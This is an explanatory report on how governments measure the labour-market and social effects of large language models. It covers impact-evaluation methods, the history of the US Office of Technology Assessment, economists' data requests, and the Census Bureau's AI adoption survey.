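# Government evaluation of the economic and social effects of large language models

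## What it means to evaluate the effects of language models on society

A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Hundreds of millions of people now use them for work, study and private conversation, and governments have begun to ask how this affects employment, pay, public information and personal life. Some governments already test the strongest models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Evaluating the models' effects on society is a different task, which draws on economics, statistics and the evaluation of public programmes.

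The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by over 100 experts, distinguishes a model from a system. A model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. A system is the model plus whatever surrounds it in a product, such as a chat window or a filter on harmful requests. Because people use systems, a company can change the effect on users by changing the price, the interface or the filter, without changing the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the models that led the field in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training anything stronger, no longer qualify.

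Most earlier AI products did one job. A program that sorts job applications, for example, has a known kind of input and a known purpose, so an evaluator can test it for that purpose. A general-purpose model can do many jobs. The University of Michigan's STPP, a public policy programme, imagined policymakers using language models to gauge opinion on a bill, patients using them to summarise biomedical knowledge and scientists using them to translate findings. One model can do all of this, so it affects several areas of society at once, and no single ministry is responsible for all of them. Evaluators have mostly responded by testing broad abilities such as reasoning, but *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) calls the link between those abilities and performance on particular real tasks "often quite tenuous".

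### From a test score to a payroll

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, usually run before release. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter definition from philosophy, that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task whenever it "tried". An impact evaluation is a study of how a model's use changes people, firms or society. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, defines it as a systematic assessment of whether, to what extent, how and why an intervention has had its intended impacts, and excludes benchmark tests. This definition suits a department that puts a chatbot on its own website, but it fits the wider economy less well because no government intended ChatGPT to achieve anything. Researchers studying its effects therefore have to decide which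 outcomes count.

Suppose a laboratory gives a model a thousand customer queries and it answers 950 of them correctly. This result measures the model's capability, but it is not enough to conclude how many people call centres will employ. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) would call the accuracy of the answers a first-order effect, meaning an immediate output of the system. Second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of using the system, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. In this scheme, benchmarks, the standard tests on fixed sets of questions, measure only first-order effects. Programme evaluation addresses whether AI assistants improve the quality of work and how productivity gains will transform different kinds of employment.

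At least five steps separate the 950 correct answers from the call centre's payroll, and any of them can stop or reverse the effect.

First, the model has to cost less than the agent for the same result. Its cost includes the fee per query, connecting it to the firm's customer records, checking its work and paying for its mistakes. Installation can be expensive even if the fee per query is low.

Managers then have to adopt the technology. They may distrust it, have years left on an outsourcing contract, or be busy with other things. Bengio and colleagues list organisational friction, integration and cost among the factors that slow adoption. They find that reported use in the United States ranges from 18 per cent in the information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture.

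Adopting a model changes little if the firm organises work as before. Call-centre agents may save a minute on each call and spend it checking the model's suggestions. If the firm reorganises the work, the result depends on which tasks the model takes over. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite finds that automating the relatively expert tasks in a job tends to lower its skill requirements, which expands employment but reduces wages. Automating the novice tasks tends to have the opposite effects. A model that handles password resets and leaves agents the angry, complicated calls might therefore lead to fewer, better-paid agents.

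The fourth step is demand. The number of agents a call centre needs is the number of calls divided by the number each agent can handle. Suppose 100 agents take 5,000 calls a day, or 50 each. If a tool raises output per agent by 25 per cent, to 62.5 calls, the centre needs only 80 agents to handle the same 5,000 calls. A gain of that size is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues report gains of 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces. But quicker service may attract more calls. At 6,250 calls a day the centre needs all 100 agents, and above that it needs to hire more.

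Finally, a centre that needs only 80 of its 100 agents may reduce hiring instead of dismissing 20. If people leave often, managers can stop recruiting and wait, and a count of layoffs would then miss the effect entirely. The lost jobs may also be abroad. Bengio and colleagues note that AI could weaken the case for sending service work overseas, so a model that a British bank installs might reduce employment in another country's statistics but not in Britain's.

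The starting score can itself mislead. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) says that a model can do well on a benchmark without having the underlying ability, or fail for an incidental reason. It proposes testing models on long, messy, real tasks, which should improve the first link of the chain but not the other five. Capability scores are a worse guide to effects on people's private lives, since models with comparable scores can behave differently enough to produce divergent outcomes for their users, according to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026). Tests on realistic work tasks still give some indication of which occupations to watch, as Bengio and colleagues say, though these tests may not reliably predict jobs or pay.

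### The counterfactual

The effect of a language model is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the model. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every impact evaluation has to estimate it.

The crudest way to estimate a language model's effect is to compare outcomes before and after its introduction. If employment in a group of call centres falls by 10 per cent in the two years after they adopt a model, this method attributes the whole fall to the model, although a weak economy or a move offshore could have caused much of it. The British government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* calls such designs a weak estimate of the counterfactual, particularly with only one measurement before and one after. Adding a comparison group improves the estimate. If similar centres without the model lost 7 per cent over the same two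 years, the better estimate of the model's effect is a fall of 3 percentage points, provided that employment in the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Most of the argument in this field is about whether that assumption holds.

Under random assignment, chance alone decides who gets the tool. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells officials to consider this option first. They can randomise who gets access, or who gets it early. Where everyone already has access, they can randomly choose people to receive training or encouragement and compare them with the rest. A government can use these methods with its own staff, but it can't realistically withhold ChatGPT from half the country's call centres.

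Wide use also makes comparison groups less reliable. A centre without the model may lose contracts to a rival that has it. Part of the gap between the two then reflects work that moved from one to the other, and total employment may hardly have changed. Under the guidance, officials should also document business as usual before an AI tool is introduced, but it is too late to do this for the first wave of language models. Researchers have to rely on whatever statistics were being collected in 2022.

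### Before release and after

Before a model is released, assessors cannot measure its effects, so they predict them from capability tests, from the tasks that make up each occupation, or from history. Analysts at the University of Michigan's STPP studied past technologies that resembled language models in form or function, and concluded that the models would, among other things, reorganise labour and expertise, reinforce inequality and increase social fragmentation. Governments can use such findings to decide where to look while they still have time to prepare. However, the findings do not show how large the effects will be, which a ministry needs to know when deciding how much to spend on retraining.

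Measurement after release can provide evidence of these effects, but it arrives late. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) observes that research on real-world impact mostly moves more slowly than AI does, which makes it hard to provide timely information on new systems. For example, a two-year study of a call centre may describe a model that the centre has since replaced. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early risk introducing ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. The British guidance suggests rapid checks during roll-out, followed by regular evaluations of medium- and long-term outcomes. This seems sensible, though it assumes that somebody is responsible for carrying out the evaluations year after year.

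### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States once had an office with roughly that job, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in October 1972, partly because members felt "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch's experts, as Representative Chuck Mosher put it in the House debate. The founding act required OTA to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, and listed economic, social and political effects alongside physical and biological ones. The fullest official history is the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, updated in April 2020.

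Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on the board that governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Committee chairs could request a study. Executive agencies had to hand over information when OTA asked for it, and the board could subpoena witnesses and documents. OTA's reports set out options without recommending one. OTA produced about 750 full assessments, background papers, memoranda and other documents, on a budget that grew from $2 million in 1974 to a little over $21 million in 1995.

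One of those studies raised questions similar to today's. *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1985) examined what computers would do to the workplace of about 45 million Americans. Two congressional committees wanted to know how many office jobs there would be, what skills they would need and whether working life would get better or worse. The advisory panel included managers from IBM and AT&T, a trade union official from the AFL-CIO and the head of an association of working women. Chapters covered training, confidentiality, work from home, offshore work and the effects on women and minorities. The report named productivity and the demand for information as two major factors in employment, and said the outcome would depend largely on how they interacted, as in the call-centre calculation above. It concluded that the long growth in office employment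 would slow and might turn into decline during the 1990s, but it also identified large areas of uncertainty.

OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Republicans had won Congress on the Contract With America, and their leaders wanted a smaller government, starting with the legislature itself. The American Institute of Physics' *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) reported that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget. OTA's $22 million was less than 1 per cent of that budget, though closing it would provide about a ninth of the cut. The debate centred on whether OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the relevant House subcommittee, praised OTA's professionals but said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, the congressional auditor, could do the same work.

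Over the years, critics had also complained that reports arrived after Congress had made its decisions, and participants in a 2018 workshop recalled that a study could take 18 months or more. Some Republicans thought OTA was biased, especially because of its criticism of President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. A 1984 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but accused one of its divisions of setting out to discredit that plan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* treats these complaints as secondary and calls short-term political symbolism "by far the primary reason" for the closure.

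Later events count against the duplication argument. If other agencies had already been doing OTA's work, they could have carried on. Congress turned to the National Academies for a while, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. It did not ask the auditor, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to try a technology assessment until 2001, when GAO chose biometric checks at the border as the subject of a pilot. By April 2020, the Congressional Research Service counted 16 GAO technology assessments. OTA's total of 750 documents is far larger, though it includes many shorter papers, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

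In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team of 49 people, with plans for as many as 140. Congress had commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to review its sources of scientific advice, and that October the academy recommended building on GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small advisory office. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, reasoning that Congress had spent two decades giving the task to GAO. Congress had never repealed the 1972 act, so it could have reopened OTA by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in its spending bill for 2020, but the final act provided nothing.

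## Who has asked for public assessment, and what it would cover

Since OTA closed, requests for this kind of work have come mostly from outside government. AI researchers made the early requests, which were fairly general. In 2025 economists told the US government which data they wanted, and in December 2026 a task force that the chipmaker NVIDIA helped set up made its own request.

### Requests from AI researchers

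In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter calling for research on how AI would affect society. More than 150 people signed it at first, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and many AI researchers. The signatories addressed it to AI researchers and made no specific demand of any government. A twelve-page paper published with the letter covered ways to check that a system works as designed, to keep it under human control, and to manage the economic effects of jobs lost to AI. The same institute later organised the March 2023 letter asking for a pause.

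In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) asked governments to invest in the capacity to systematically measure and monitor what AI systems can do and what effects they have. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes.

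They suggested starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy question. For example, a government could track where organisations deploy AI for economically important tasks to learn how it might change people's jobs, or count the AI systems in use in each industry to learn which industries to watch. The cheapest version would give extra money to teams that already do similar work, and the most ambitious would create a new department.

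Much of Whittlestone and Clark's thinking came from the testing of facial recognition. In 2018 researchers on the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The next year NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously. They also said that governments should have only the access an ordinary customer has. That is enough to test a facial recognition system for bias. But anyone studying ChatGPT's effect on jobs would want to know how many people use it and what they use it for, and a customer can't find out either.

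*What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues, 2022), a University of Michigan study published in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, predicted the effects of language models specifically, by analogy with past technologies. Besides effects on work and inequality, it predicted that language models would worsen environmental injustice, increase the demand for personal data and spread quickly into existing infrastructure. For example, American highway planners in the 1960s displaced over 30,000 Black and immigrant families a year, so the team expected companies to build data centres on cheap land and displace poor residents too. The comparison may overstate how many people would be displaced, since a data centre needs a single site rather than a continuous strip through a city.

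The Michigan team wrote recommendations for policymakers, developers and scientists. Its complaint most relevant to public assessment was that developers did not have to publish their models' accuracy or test results. There was also no universal standard of quality, so outsiders could not easily judge the models.

Two later proposals also went to governments. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) set out how the British government could monitor AI, as it already monitors other sectors, and which gaps the government was well placed to fill. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommended that governments set up incident reporting systems and pay academics and auditors to measure and predict AI's capabilities and risks.

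### Requests from economists

In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress called for the National Academies to study AI's current and future impact on the American workforce. The result was *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). Economists also wanted a continuing supply of data.

On 3 January 2025 the American Economic Association's statistics committee brought together 40 experts from universities, companies and federal statistical agencies to discuss which economic effects of AI to measure. According to the association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), their three priorities were changes in labour demand, wages and job losses; gains in productivity and new products; and changes in the skills and tasks that occupations involve. They also discussed competition, which affects who benefits. If AI lowers a company's costs, strong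 competitors force it to cut prices, but a company without them can keep the savings as profit.

Participants in the session addressed their requests to more than one group. They urged economists to defend the funding of federal business surveys and to propose changes to the official codes for industries and occupations. Only one entry in the 2022 industry codes refers specifically to AI, and it covers research laboratories. The 2018 occupation codes have none, so someone who builds language models may count as an ordinary software developer. The government expected to finish revising the industry codes in 2027 and the occupation codes in 2028, so a mistake in the new codes could make the statistics less precise well into the 2030s.

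The most specific request is *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised and 42 economists and policy experts signed. The signatories included four Nobel laureates in economics, two former chairs of the Federal Reserve and two scholars from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. They wrote to the Labor Secretary on 9 September 2025, asking the department to make high-quality, timely data on AI and jobs a top priority. In particular, they asked for improvements to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that produces the US unemployment rate: a larger sample, a remedy for falling response rates and a supplement of questions about AI.

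Sample size matters because the groups of most interest are small. Suppose the survey reaches 500 people aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and 6 per cent of them are unemployed. If the survey drew these people at random, the standard error would be the square root of 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 500, or about 1.1 percentage points, so the margin of error would be about 2 points either way. Unemployment in the group could rise from 6 to 8 per cent without the survey showing it convincingly.

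The government last enlarged the sample in 2001, from 50,000 to 60,000 households. Another 20 per cent increase would shrink the margin of error by only about 9 per cent, because the margin falls with the square root of the sample size. Halving the margin would require a sample four times as large. For small groups, payroll records look more promising because they cover huge numbers of jobs, although private companies own them and large firms are overrepresented.

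### The 2026 task force

The latest request is *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) that came out on 2 December 2026. SCSP, a non-profit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness, ran the task force behind the report jointly with NVIDIA. The task force made 19 recommendations for governments, companies and others to design or carry out within 12 to 24 months.

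Only one of the task force's 19 recommendations is about data. The Labor Department would lead a partnership, run by its Bureau of Labor Statistics, to combine data from industry, states and educational institutions and produce continuous indicators of AI adoption, hiring, wages and changes in work. The task force also wanted the government to set thresholds in advance, so that support for workers starts if the labour market crosses them. Of the other recommendations, three would widen access to AI, six concern education, and nine cover help for workers and the sharing of economic gains. None of the recommendations is law or has confirmed government funding, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026).

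NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome, since the task force recommended subsidised AI accounts for students and small businesses, which would raise demand for the chips NVIDIA sells. When SCSP (2026) announced the members in March, NVIDIA's co-founder Chris Malachowsky was one of four co-chairs, with SCSP's president, a Republican senator and a Democratic senator. OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada was a member. The list included no trade unionist, whereas OTA had put one on its advisory panel for office automation in the 1980s.

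Some of the task force's proposals, such as a fund for workers and communities, don't obviously serve its sponsor. The fund might draw on revenue from the AI sector, but the task force didn't specify an amount or a mechanism. It also concluded that AI had not caused mass unemployment and that evidence on entry-level hiring was mixed. Those conclusions suit a company that sells AI hardware, but other researchers can check them against public statistics.

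### What a full evaluation would cover

The most precise of these requests concern work. Two frameworks that AI researchers published in 2023 focus more on public information and private life.

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between what evaluators can learn from a system alone and what depends on the society around it. Seven categories concern the system: bias; cultural values and sensitive content; uneven performance between groups; privacy; financial cost; environmental impact; and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. Five concern society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government worked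 on the categories in workshops because no official standard defined which impacts to evaluate or how.

Solaiman and colleagues focused on harms. A government would have to count benefits as well, because a tool that eliminates some jobs may also make a service cheaper or better.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. In its example of misinformation, a capability test measures how likely a system is to produce false statements. A study of human interaction examines whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is using the system and whether the product labels its output clearly. At the systemic layer, researchers look for changes in public knowledge or in trust in the media, which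 depend partly on whether a country has fact-checkers and authoritative sources. A system that rarely makes errors could do more harm than one that makes them often if people trust it enough to stop checking its output.

Weidinger and colleagues also reviewed the evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Few covered human interaction or systemic impact, and socioeconomic harms were among the least covered areas. Even the 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, had gaps, because many dealt only with binary gender or skin colour and left out age, religion and social class. The review counted only methods already applied to a generative AI system, so it may have missed relevant work in economics.

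Later researchers have mostly refined these frameworks. The orders of effect that Schwartz and colleagues proposed in 2025 resemble the three layers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treated evaluation as a problem of measurement in social science and divided it into four levels: a broad concept, a precise definition of it, an instrument and the resulting measurements. To study emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, researchers might define it as distress when the chatbot is unavailable, write a questionnaire about that distress and then collect scores. Critics can then say whether they object to the definition or to the questionnaire. Psychologists, users and officials can debate the definition without knowing how a model works.

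Economists, by contrast, have mostly started with surveys and payrolls. Goldschlag emphasised in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that a statistic needs the right unit of observation, meaning the person, firm or other thing that each record describes. For instance, a survey of workers can show that they lost their jobs, but it is a poor way to find out why employers cut those jobs.

The table below draws on both approaches. The indicators are examples, and a government could reasonably choose others. An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with, whether or not anyone uses it for that work.

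| Area | Indicator | Unit of observation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Number of people aged 22 to 25 in work | Occupation | Occupations with low exposure scores, before and after ChatGPT's release |
| Pay | Hourly pay of people who stay in the same occupation | Worker | Workers in less exposed occupations whose pay had been rising at the same rate |
| Productivity | Customer problems solved per hour | Worker or team | Colleagues who have not yet received the tool |
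| Inequality | Pay gap between the top and bottom tenths of earners | Region | Similar regions where firms use less AI |
| Education | Score in a supervised exam without AI | Student | Students in classes that chance selects to receive AI later |
| Public information | Correct answers to factual questions about an election | Voter | Voters whom researchers randomly ask to use a search engine instead |
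| Mental health | Score on a standard loneliness questionnaire after several months | User | People whom researchers randomly ask to use chatbots less |
| Energy | Electricity demand and household prices | Local grid | Similar grids without a new data centre |

The comparisons between occupations or regions are weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons. For instance, occupations with high exposure scores tend to be ones that people can do from home, and Goldschlag cites research suggesting that changes in remote work might explain some of the apparent effect of AI.

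The employment row is hard to fill because household surveys record people's occupations but little about their employers, while business surveys generally record the employer and omit occupations. Suppose a bank adopts a language model and dismisses a programmer. The household survey shows an unemployed programmer, and the business survey shows a bank with AI and one fewer employee. Researchers have to link the records to connect the two, as participants in the American Economic Association's session suggested.

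One data set can sometimes serve several rows. The association's summary describes a study of taxi drivers who received an AI app that suggested routes with high demand. The researchers measured how long each driver cruised between fares. Cruising time fell for less skilled drivers and did not change for skilled ones, so average productivity rose and the gap between drivers narrowed.

The table's rows have no common unit, so an evaluator can't add a fall in loneliness to a rise in electricity prices. Somebody has to decide how much each matters. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evaluation is never neutral, since even choosing what to evaluate involves a value judgement. The table also omits concentration of authority, one of Solaiman and colleagues' five societal categories, because it is hard to name a single indicator for it, and market shares capture only part of it.

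### The case for public assessment

Companies know more than anyone about how people use their models, but they profit from favourable findings. *Accelerating research can help fill the AI knowledge gaps for U.S. policymakers*, from Equitable Growth, a think tank concerned with inequality, makes the usual argument that policymakers should not have to rely solely on evidence from the corporations that sell the technology. The think tank added that the largest technology firms have the computing power for the most advanced research and that their lobbyists were already filling gaps in Washington's knowledge.

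Data that companies share voluntarily can mislead even when every company tells the truth. Suppose 100 firms of equal size adopt AI. Forty cut their workforce by 10 per cent and the other 60 make no change, so total employment falls by 4 per cent. Half of the firms without cuts share data with researchers, but only a tenth of the firms with cuts do. The researchers see 30 stable firms and four that cut jobs, and calculate a fall of about 1.2 per cent. The American Economic Association's summary warns of this kind of bias. A compulsory survey with a representative sample would largely avoid it.

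Other researchers can rarely check a study that uses one firm's private data. The summary cites a 2024 paper which reported that a firm's scientists discovered 44 per cent more new materials with AI assistance. In May 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the paper's data.

These arguments show that companies shouldn't be the only source of evidence, but governments may still need their data. Participants in the association's session thought that detailed records from AI suppliers could make new kinds of research possible, and no household survey can reproduce those records. Public sources also have weaknesses. HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI's impact* (2025) notes that, a month before the economists wrote to the Labor Secretary, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after disappointing jobs reports.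 If its head can be fired over unwelcome figures, a statistical agency needs legal protection as much as funding.

Disagreement among experts is another reason to measure AI's effects. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* reports that some economists expect modest effects on employment in the near term, while several AI developers and other economists warn of large ones within one to five years. These outcomes call for very different policies, so data that could show early which one is happening would be valuable. The signatories of the economists' letter disagreed about AI's effects and about what governments should do, but they all asked for the same data.

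Outside the labour market, governments often lack even basic facts about AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that most governments do not know whether their courts or utility companies use it, and do not track how it changes the media or elections. A single company could tell them about its own customers, but not about an election as a whole.

### Objections and replies

Critics point out that measurement lags behind the technology. In its 2023 Annual Business Survey, the US Census Bureau asked firms about their use of AI from 2020 to 2022, a period that ended weeks after ChatGPT's release. The bureau published the results in autumn 2024.

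Participants in the American Economic Association's session replied that the main economic effects would take years to appear, so comprehensive data were worth the wait. Computers were common long before their effects showed up in productivity statistics. The lag is also a reason to start early, because, as Goldschlag notes, the longer firms have used AI, the harder they find it to separate its effects from other changes.

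This reply works for slow changes but is less convincing for emergencies. Under the task force's plan, for example, the government might start extra support after three bad months in a row. If each month's figures appear a month later, help would arrive about four months after the trouble begins. The government could act on a single bad month instead, but because of the sampling error calculated above, it would sometimes be responding to a chance result.

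A second objection is that broad mandates are vague. An instruction to study AI's "societal impacts" could cover almost anything, and an agency could satisfy it with a report that nobody uses. Whittlestone and Clark foresaw a version of this problem, in which a government pays for a measurement body with no connection to the officials making decisions. They recommended pilot projects with a clear policy need and a named user inside government. The economists' letter meets much of that standard by focusing on one department and one main survey. But a government that did everything in the letter would learn nothing about loneliness or elections, and the association's session also set aside people's use of AI outside work. Separate mandates for health, education and media regulators would probably work better than one mandate for everything.

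Opponents of regulation also worry that assessment will lead to it. AEI's *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors and What Should They Watch* notes that the EU's AI Act runs to 272 pages, and cites the economist Frank Knight's regard for entrepreneurial judgement. Assessment and regulation are connected. Whittlestone and Clark said that their system would speed up regulation, and that governments could use it to test whether products comply with the law and to publish rankings that put pressure on companies.

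They also argued that poor information leads to worse laws, because policymakers surprised by new products would respond with hurried and imprecise legislation. Measurement can also show that a feared harm has not happened, which weakens the case for new rules. The two AEI scholars who signed the economists' letter evidently saw no contradiction between wanting data and being wary of government. Whether measurement leads to regulation depends largely on what an agency measures. Product tests give a regulator something to enforce, whereas an unemployment rate for young programmers is more likely to lead to spending on training.

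Fear of regulation can still weaken the evidence. Participants in the association's session reported that boards worry about findings being traced to their firms, and some thought companies were becoming less willing to share data. Statistical agencies have long addressed this concern by keeping individual firms' records confidential and letting approved researchers study them in secure centres. A body that both collected the data and enforced the rules would find it harder to promise confidentiality.

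## Surveys of who uses AI at work

Governments that want to know how AI affects work usually begin with an adoption rate, the share of firms or people who use AI under a stated definition of use. In the United States, the official rate for businesses comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which runs every two weeks and has included questions about AI since September 2023. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the bureau's data, gives a national rate of 25.0 per cent for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3 per cent a year earlier. A small change in the bureau's method could move that rate by several percentage points.

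### How the Census Bureau makes the rate

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a sampling frame, the list from which the bureau draws its sample, that covers businesses with employees but excludes farms, railways, religious organisations, private households and government. The bureau builds a new frame every year, but the one it used until July 2026 came from its 2023 register of businesses, so a company founded in 2024 had no chance of selection. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, cites research showing that younger firms tend to be active users of AI, so the old register probably lowers the survey's estimate of AI use a little.

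The bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses from the frame, taking the same percentage from each combination of state and sector. It splits them into six panels of about 200,000 and invites one panel to answer every two weeks, so each business gets an invitation every 12 weeks for a year. Answering the 24 online questions is voluntary, and the bureau does not count late replies. Goldschlag puts the response rate at about 10 to 15 per cent, or 20,000 to 30,000 replies per round.

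The bureau then weights the replies to account for firms that did not respond. Suppose each business in the sample represents five in the country, and the bureau invites 1,000 businesses with four or fewer employees in one state. If 100 reply, it multiplies the weight of each reply by ten, so each represents 50 businesses. The bureau then adjusts the weights again to correct the balance between sectors. To get the adoption rate, it divides the total weight of the firms that answered yes by the total weight of all the firms that answered the question.

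The published rate includes firms that chose "do not know" in its denominator, which in effect treats them as non-users. Allen reports that these firms were about 10 to 11 per cent of respondents at the end of 2025. If 18 per cent of firms say yes and 10 per cent don't know, the published rate is 18 per cent and the rate among firms that gave a definite answer is 20 per cent, and both are correct.

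The results come out every two weeks and cover a period less than a month earlier. But the bureau withholds figures that might identify a business or are based on too few replies, and Goldschlag found that about 28 per cent of the state-level figures on AI use were missing for 2023 to 2025.

### The slower survey and the household survey

The Census Bureau also runs the Annual Business Survey, which covers 300,000 to 850,000 firms depending on the year. Firms have to answer it, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Mandates Three Key Business Surveys for 2026* (2026). Its longer form lets researchers study AI use alongside much else about a firm, which the short BTOS form does not allow. The Census Project's *Follow-up Comments Requested on Revising the Annual Business Survey* (2026) lists research and development, innovation and the demographics of businesses among the survey's subjects.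 The bureau is now merging it with a separate survey of business research.

The bureau has not asked about AI in every annual survey. It asked about AI in 2019 and 2023, and about related technologies, such as machine vision, in 2018 and 2021. The 2023 survey, which had a two-year delay, found that about 6 per cent of firms used AI. Goldschlag recommends asking about AI every year.

The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, can't show AI use because it has no question about it. Interviewers ask whether people have a job, whether they have looked for one in the past month and what occupation they work in. But Beech (2026) warns in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that single occupations, such as computer programmers, are hard to follow. Researchers make up for the missing question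 by giving occupations exposure scores and using those as a proxy for actual use.

### What the wording did

Until the autumn of 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". From 17 November it asked about use "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from 10 to 17 per cent. A furniture maker whose owner drafts advertisements with ChatGPT, for example, could reasonably have answered no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one.

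Some of that rise was real growth, because firms kept adopting AI during the six weeks when a government shutdown stopped the survey between the old wording and the new. According to Allen, the old series had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, a rate that would add about half a point in six weeks. The change in wording therefore probably accounts for more than six of the seven points.

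Sampling error is much smaller than the effect of the change of wording. For a simple random sample of 25,000 replies and a rate of 17 per cent, the standard error is the square root of 0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 25,000, or about 0.24 points, so the margin is roughly half a point either way. Weighting makes the true margin somewhat wider. To estimate it, the bureau divides the replies into ten groups, recalculates the rate ten times, leaving out a different group each time, and checks how much the rate varies. Even if the margin were a full point, the change of wording would have moved the rate by seven times as much.

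The effect also differed between industries. Allen calculates that measured use rose by 159 per cent, or 7.5 percentage points, in manufacturing and by 47 per cent, or 10.6 points, in professional services. Manufacturers had apparently been using AI in the office and leaving it out of their answers. The measured gap between the two industries was therefore wider in relative terms before November 2025 than afterwards.

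The figure is even higher when the survey asks about workers instead of the firm. In a longer set of questions that the bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026, 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function, but workers used it for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 replies to those questions and found that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it, and that in some firms that have adopted it, workers do not use it for their tasks.

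The bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The programmer Simon Willison, who noticed the change while updating a chart, wondered in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) whether it would affect the results. The question also has new examples that mention generative tools for marketing and coding, which might prompt a few more firms to say yes.

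The name change seems to have had a small effect so far. The national rate was 24.6 per cent in the last round with the old name, then 24.2 and 25.0 per cent in the next two. Successive rounds go to different panels, so comparing each panel with its own answers 12 weeks earlier is fairer. Over those 12 weeks, the rate rose from 21.8 to 24.2 per cent in one panel and from 22.4 to 25.0 per cent in the next. The national rate had risen by 3.1 points in the 12 weeks before the change, so growth may have slowed slightly, but the difference is within sampling error.

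### The firms that do not answer

Suppose 25,000 businesses in a panel of 200,000 reply to a survey, and 17 per cent of them use AI. If only 12 per cent of the 175,000 that did not reply use AI, the true rate for the whole panel is 12.6 per cent. If 22 per cent of them do, the true rate is 21.4 per cent. In either case, a five-point difference between the two groups makes the published figure wrong by more than four points, about nine times the sampling margin. Inviting more businesses would not reduce this error unless a larger share of them replied.

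The weights partly solve the problem by correcting for differences in response between states, sectors and sizes of firm. But the top size class in the weighting starts at 20 employees, so a reply from a firm of 25 people can stand in for one of 5,000 that did not respond. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in the spring of 2026, nearly twice the national rate.

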